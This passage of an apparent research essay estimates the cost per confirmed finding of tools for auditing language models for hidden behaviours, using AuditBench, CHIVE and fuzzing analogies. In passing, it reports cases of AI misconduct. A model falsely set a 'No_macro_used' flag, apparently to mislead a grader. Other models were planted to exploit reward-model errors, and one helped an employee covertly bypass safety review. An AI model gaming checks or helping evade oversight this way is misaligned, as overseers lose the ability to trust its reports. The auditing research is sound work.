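| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating an answer its own reasoning contradicts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

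Both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every case. Their training data predates the NLA paper, so they could not have memorised its conclusions.

The test covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have included helpful details by accident. Earlier work had reported that Claude plans rhymes, and one or both models may have learned this in training. In the case of the repeated wrong answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected memorised errors before they used the NLA, which then supported that hypothesis.

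Even so, the results are a good reason to give tools less credit for hypotheses. A tool should get credit for how much it improves on a list of guesses from a model that has read the transcript. If the right explanation was already among the first three guesses, the tool saved at most two tests. In CHIVE, $0.96 paid for 10 to 15 experiments, or 6 to 10 cents each, so avoiding two would save less than 20 cents. The saving would be much larger if each test meant searching the training data or retraining the model.

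### When a tool can still earn its cost

The guessing test works only if someone has already noticed and described a behaviour. An auditor with thousands of transcripts may not know which ones to examine, and one investigating a fine-tuned model may not know what kind of problem to look for. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation tools can generate useful hypotheses in both situations. Flagging one unusual transcript that nobody would otherwise have read could make a tool worthwhile, even if any model could have guessed the explanation afterwards.

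Tools may also be worth using when no experiment can settle the question. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model's output contains the false statement but not the possible motive.

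Such claims are also the hardest to confirm. Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to tests of whether a model knows it is being evaluated. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the signs of awareness in NLA descriptions, as expected. But the same would happen if the activations encoded only how artificial a prompt looked, and not a belief about being tested. An auditor should therefore record a result like this as a hypothesis with some independent support, not as a confirmed cause.

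Auditors can at least measure how much the tool added by having another model read the transcript without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published model assessments lack this comparison. Running it on a 10,000-token transcript would cost about five cents in input tokens at $5 per million.

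## How should findings per unit of effort be calculated?

The cost of a finding is everything an auditor spends on an audit, including a share of the cost of building the tools, divided by the number of distinct problems the audit confirms. The result depends heavily on what is counted in each term. In the worked example below, a free public SAE costs less per finding than a trained activation oracle for up to four audits, and more from the fifth. If we use a different published count of the SAE's successes, the oracle is cheaper from the first audit.

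### The formula

cost per finding = (F/M + S + nr + wh + V) / D

- F is the cost of training the tool, including labels and failed training runs.
- M is the number of audits that share the tool.
- S is the cost of preparing the tool for this target.
- n is the number of runs, and r is the cost of each one.
- h is the number of human hours, and w is the hourly wage.
- V is the cost of testing every lead, including those that turn out to be wrong.
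- D is the number of distinct confirmed findings.

M is a forecast, and it should count only the audits expected before the developer has retrained the model so heavily that the tool no longer works on it.

It is easy to underestimate r. The earlier figure of 12.5 cents per AuditBench run covered only the 25,000 tokens the agent wrote, but an agent also rereads its growing transcript at every step. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured this for Petri, the automated testing tool. The auditing model used 467,000 tokens in an average run and wrote only 11,000 of them. Another 150,000 were new input, and 306,000 came from a cache, which costs much less per token. If AuditBench's agent had the same mix, its 25,000 written tokens would come with 341,000 tokens of new input and 695,000 cached tokens. At assumed prices of $5, $1 and $0.10 per million, a run would cost

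(25,000 × $5 + 341,000 × $1 + 695,000 × $0.10) ÷ 1 million = $0.54

This is over four times the earlier figure. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that without caching, CHIVE's investigation stage would have cost about $2.60 per behaviour instead of $0.96.

### What to count as a finding

The result can differ several-fold depending on what is counted. One CHIVE run cost about $3,300 and included 1,736 investigations. The dataset for Gemma 3 27B contains 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims drawn from them, and 1,294 of those claims passed the quality filters. If the $3,300 applies to Gemma, the cost per unit is as follows.

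| Unit counted | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations in the run | 1,736 | $1.90 |
| Investigations in the dataset | 1,408 | $2.34 |
| Claims about individual edits | 4,433 | $0.74 |
| Claims that passed the filters | 1,294 | $2.55 |

The investigations in the dataset are the closest match to confirmed findings. The total includes the money spent on the other 328, because an auditor can't know in advance which investigations will fail. Claims are a poor unit because each investigation supplies up to two edits that changed the behaviour and two that didn't, so a count of claims includes hypotheses that the experiments refuted.

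Duplicates also inflate the count. If 16 runs all report the same planted behaviour, the auditor has one finding. When a target has only one behaviour, the expected value of D is the chance that at least one run finds it, so it can't exceed 1 however many runs the auditor does.

Duplicates are harder to recognise when nobody planted the behaviour. CHIVE's source of prompts included large families of near-identical automated requests, and a single oddity could have appeared in all of them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore kept at most five prompts from any group that began with the same 100 characters. Software testers have a similar problem. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it isn't obvious whether two inputs that crash a program expose the same vulnerability.

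A workable rule for audits is to count behaviours that share a confirmed cause as one finding and list them under that cause. The model that exploits reward-model errors would then yield one finding with up to 52 behaviours, instead of 52 findings.

False leads add to the effort but not to D. An auditor of a real model who received a report like AuditBench's would have to test all ten guesses.

### When an expensive tool overtakes a cheap one

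Let v be the variable cost of one audit, S + nr + wh + V. Suppose tool A costs more to build than tool B but less to use, and both find the same number of problems. Tool A becomes cheaper overall once the number of audits exceeds

M* = (F_A − F_B) / (v_B − v_A)

For example, an SAE for one layer of Gemma 3 27B costs an estimated $2,330 with labels, and an oracle costs about $105 (35 H100-hours at $3 each). Applying the SAE to a 10,000-token transcript costs almost nothing, while getting five oracle answers at every token costs $0.42. The total costs are therefore equal after ($2,330 − $105) ÷ $0.42 = about 5,300 transcripts. With one answer per token, the oracle costs $0.08 per transcript, and the break-even point rises to about 27,800 transcripts. An auditor with a few hundred transcripts would spend less with the oracle, if the two tools were equally good at finding problems.

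Usually they aren't, so each cost has to be divided by the findings it produces:

M* = (F_A/D_A − F_B/D_B) / (v_B/D_B − v_A/D_A)

### An SAE and an oracle on the same target

AuditBench compares an SAE with an oracle on the same target, using the same agent and budget. For the document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 14 of 16 with the oracle. Suppose a developer has many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a hidden behaviour that is equally hard to find, and pays for one run on each.

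| Term | SAE | Oracle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0 | $270 | Public SAE; 90 H200-hours at $3, as reported in *Activation Oracles* |
| S | $1.25 | $0.30 | Filtering 1.25 million tokens of labels at $1 per million; generating 250,000 tokens of answers |
| nr | $0.54 | $0.54 | One run, as estimated above |
| wh | $50 | $50 | Half an hour at $100 to read the report and test results (assumed) |
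| V | $27.50 | $27.50 | Ten guesses at $2.75 each, the estimated full price of a CHIVE investigation |
| D | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 and 14 successes in 16 runs |

The costs per finding are then:

- SAE: $79.29 ÷ 0.5 = $159
- oracle: ($270/M + $78.34) ÷ 0.875 = $309/M + $90

An oracle used for a single audit costs $398 per finding. Over five audits the cost falls to $151, slightly less than the SAE's, and over 56 audits, one for each AuditBench target, it falls to $95.

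The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Audits needed for the oracle to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Wage of $0 | 12 |
| Wage of $200 | 3 |
| SAE success rate of 72% | 15 |
| SAE success rate of 28% | 2 |
| SAE success rate of 3 in 16 | 1 |
| SAE success rate of 14 in 16, the same as the oracle's | 285 |
| Developer has to train the SAE, at $2,330 | 1 |

The break-even point depends most on the success rate. The 28% and 72% are the ends of the SAE's 95% confidence interval, so chance alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 2 to 15 audits. The 3 in 16 comes from another version of the same study. If the two tools were equally successful, the oracle would save only 95 cents per audit and take 285 audits to pay for itself.

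A higher wage favours the oracle, even though both tools take the same number of hours, because half of the SAE hours go into audits that find nothing.

The free SAE also makes a large difference. A developer who had to train one would do better with the oracle from the first audit onward. The $2,330 estimate is for Gemma 3 27B, so it is probably too low for a 70B model.

But neither tool is the best value for this target. Scaffolded prompting succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and needs no training. The extra text it generates adds about 7 cents per run, so each finding costs roughly $78 ÷ 0.9375 = $83. The oracle costs at least $90 per finding, however many audits share its training cost. The gap between 14 and 15 successes could easily be chance, but the oracle would need a clearly higher success rate to justify any training cost.

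For the model that exploits reward-model errors, M doesn't affect the ranking. Ten runs have at least a 72% chance of finding the hidden objective with an NLA and at most a 26% chance with an SAE. If the tools cost as much to train as they would for Gemma 3 27B, the training cost per finding in a single audit is at most $3,680 ÷ 0.72 ≈ $5,100 for the NLA and at least $2,330 ÷ 0.26 ≈ $9,000 for the SAE. Using the tools in more audits reduces both figures in proportion. The ranking would reverse if an NLA reused from the original model succeeded no more often than the SAE, since the SAE costs less to build.

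### Credit only for what the baseline misses

A tool shouldn't get credit for problems the auditor would have found without it. The relevant figure is the marginal cost of an additional finding:

cost per additional finding = (cost with tool − cost of baseline) / (D with tool − D of baseline)

On document-trained models with SFT, agents with one of AuditBench's five white-box tools succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% for agents with chat alone. Dividing runs by successes gives 2.1 runs per success with a tool, but chat alone would have produced most of those successes. It takes 1 ÷ (0.469 − 0.402) ≈ 15 runs with a tool to get one more success than the same number of runs with chat alone.

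On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. The best tool beat chat alone by 2.1 percentage points, or one additional success for about every 48 runs. For the nine that did worse, the effort per additional finding is undefined because they produced no additional findings.

An average can also obscure a tool's usefulness for finding particular behaviors. Agents that could read summaries from Petri did worse overall than agents with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). But in 41 of 64 runs, they identified the habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 of 64 for chat alone. In 37 of 64 runs, they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals, compared with 60 of 64 for chat alone.

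Suppose an auditor has one target of each kind and has already run chat once on each. If these rates apply to every version of the two models, another chat run on each target would add 0.25 findings on average, while a Petri run on each would add 0.51. These two behaviours are extreme cases, but they show why a study should report which problems each tool found as well as how many.

Software testers already make this kind of comparison. *FunFuzz* (2026) evaluates a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program many generated inputs to try to make it fail. The study removed duplicate failures and reported which of the rest competing fuzzers had missed within the same 24 hours.

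When the task is to explain a single behaviour, the baseline is a model that has read the transcript. No tool in the CHIVE experiment improved on that baseline. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can usually produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. By the earlier estimates, a CHIVE experiment costs 13 to 16 cents, including running the target and classifying its responses, so testing 10 to 100 guesses would cost between about $1.30 and $16. If a prompt edit can test the hypothesis, a tool that immediately supplies the right one would save at most about $16.

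### How the cost rises during an audit

The first problems in an audit are usually the easiest to find, so a cost per finding also depends on when the auditor stops. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied this for software interfaces. They used data from 11 studies in which test users or expert evaluators looked for problems, and fitted the formula

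Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

where i is the number of people, N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one person finds an average problem. On average, N was 41 and λ was 0.31.

In one example, a study costs $4,000 plus $600 per evaluator, and each problem found is worth $15,000. Four evaluators find about 32 problems at an average cost of $202 each, while sixteen find nearly all 41 at an average of $333. But the sixteenth evaluator finds only 0.049 new problems on average, so the marginal cost per problem is about $12,300.

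The ratio of benefits to costs is highest at 4.4 evaluators, but hiring up to 16 is worthwhile because each additional one still brings in more than $600. Likewise, an auditor who stopped at the lowest average cost per finding would miss problems that were worth paying to find.

They also considered designers who fix problems and test again. Adding a $20,000 cost for each new version of the interface raised the number of evaluators that gave the best ratio from 4.4 to 7.9. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is expensive to retrain should audit each version more thoroughly.

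The formula can also estimate how much remains to be found, using only two evaluations:

λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1), and N = Found(1)/λ

Suppose agents are listing a model's odd habits. If an average report contains 10 habits and an average pair of reports contains 16 distinct habits between them, λ is 0.4 and N is 25. Estimates from so few reports are rough. In the usability data, the standard deviation of the estimated N was 21% of the observed N with four evaluators and 9% with six.

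The formula assumes each evaluation is independent of earlier ones, which is reasonable for separate agent runs. But using one average λ for every problem causes the same error as averaging success rates over different targets. For the two behaviours above, chat's average rate is 0.60, and the formula predicts that three runs per target find 94% of such behaviours, whereas calculating each behaviour separately gives 80%.

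One warning sign is a large number of problems that turn up only once. In a test of an office system, 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. Nielsen and Landauer thought this suggested that more users would have revealed more problems.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give every bug its own probability. If a fuzzer has a probability pᵢ of triggering bug i with each input, and the program has S bugs, the expected number found after n inputs is

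S(n) = S − Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

In one study, researchers ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug.

If each doubling of effort adds one finding, an auditor has one finding after 1 run, two after 2, three after 4, four after 8 and five after 16. The average after 16 runs is 3.2 runs per finding, but the fifth finding took 8 more runs.

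This pattern appears when a few bugs are common and many are rare. Böhme and Falk note that it fails if there is only one bug or all bugs are equally likely. An AuditBench target has one planted behaviour, so the pattern does not hold there. While the chance of finding that behaviour is small, doubling the number of runs nearly doubles the chance. The effort per finding measured on such a benchmark is probably too low for the later findings in an audit of an ordinary model, which may have many problems of very different rarity.

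Nobody appears to have measured whether problems in language models follow the same pattern as software bugs. A researcher could run a first test on the public CHIVE data by merging duplicate behaviours and counting how many new ones appear each time the number of prompts doubles. The comparison with fuzzing is limited because the fuzzers had crashes as a clear signal, while somebody has to judge whether a model's reply is a problem. An auditing agent also chooses its next question deliberately, which could slow the rise in effort needed for each new finding.

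Security practitioners who discussed the fuzzing results with Böhme and Falk argued for improving fuzzers rather than adding machines, because a better method can make a particular bug far easier to find. Scaffolded prompting had this effect in the audit of the regulation model.

### When no run succeeds

If no run succeeds, D is zero and the formula gives no answer. The auditor can still put an upper limit on the success rate. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

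(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

In one version of the AuditBench results, chat fails in all 16 runs on the regulation model. For 16 failures in 16 runs, the upper limit on the success rate is 19% by the approximation and 17% by the exact calculation, so the true rate could still be one in six. In the worked example, a chat run costs about $78 with reading and testing, so the cost per finding would be at least $78 ÷ 0.17, or about $460. Showing that a success rate is below 3% takes about 100 failures in a row.

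This limit applies to one agent looking for one kind of problem, not to the total number of problems in the model. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* makes the same point about a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both, but the study argues that this doesn't work for fuzzing because the samples aren't independent and duplicates are hard to identify.

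*STADS* (2018) is more optimistic and uses methods from ecology to estimate the remaining risk and decide when to stop. In its example, a client wants the probability of discovering a vulnerability to be below 1 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, this would take 300 million independent inputs without a discovery, which a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs per second could finish in 83 hours. The same number of agent runs, at 54 cents each, would cost $162 million, so audits can't offer comparable guarantees.

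### One ratio or a curve

If findings per unit of effort is a single ratio, an auditor can score well by collecting many trivial findings. CHIVE found that one model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, apparently because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold". It also found that a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. Each finding adds one to D, but a developer would care far more about the first.

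Weighting findings by severity would help if there were agreed weights. Nielsen and Landauer could assign $1,000, $15,000 or $200,000 to a usability problem, depending on how heavily people would use the software. It is much harder to put a dollar value on the harm from a model's hidden behaviour, so a weighted total would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion. It is better to define a few severity classes before the audit and report D for each.

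The ratio is still useful for choosing between tools within a severity class, but it gives the result at only one budget. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct confirmed findings against the money spent so far, with one curve for each tool and one for the baseline. Training and preparation costs appear separately, so readers can apply their own M and wage.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does something similar for security agents. It records what each run costs and calculates the success rate at every spending limit up to the maximum. The agents don't know their overall budget, so they have no reason to behave differently as the limit approaches.

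For NLAs, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* plots audit success against the number of descriptions read. On the datasets where relevant positions were rare, reading eight descriptions per transcript achieved 49% of the success of reading them all when the positions were chosen by the best method, and 19% when they were chosen at random. The study also illustrates the danger of counting raw output, since generating ten times as many descriptions produces ten times as many relevant ones, even if they all concern the same threat.

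The best tool for a small budget may not be the best for a large one, because curves of findings against effort can cross. In the *FunFuzz* experiment, one competing fuzzer levelled off early while FunFuzz kept finding new failures for the full 24 hours. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power law that falls faster for simple fuzzers than for people. In its projections, simple fuzzers find almost nothing new after a few months, while people are still finding vulnerabilities ten years later.

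A period without new findings isn't always a reason to stop. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that in many projects that fuzzers had tested continuously for years, long quiet periods were followed by bursts of new bugs. This was partly because the software kept changing, which would not happen in an audit of a fixed model.

### What a study should report

- Training cost, with GPU type and hours, labels or other purchased text, and failed training runs.
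- Preparation cost for each target, and the number of audits expected to share the tool.
- The number of runs, including failures, with written, new input and cached tokens for each.
- Human hours for setup, reading and checking, without converting them into money.
- The number of leads tested, how many were false, and the cost of testing them.
- Distinct confirmed findings by severity class, with the rule for merging duplicates.
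- The same results for chat alone or the transcript alone, and which findings only the tool produced.
- A discovery curve for each tool and the baseline, with confidence intervals, or the 3/n bound if nothing turned up.
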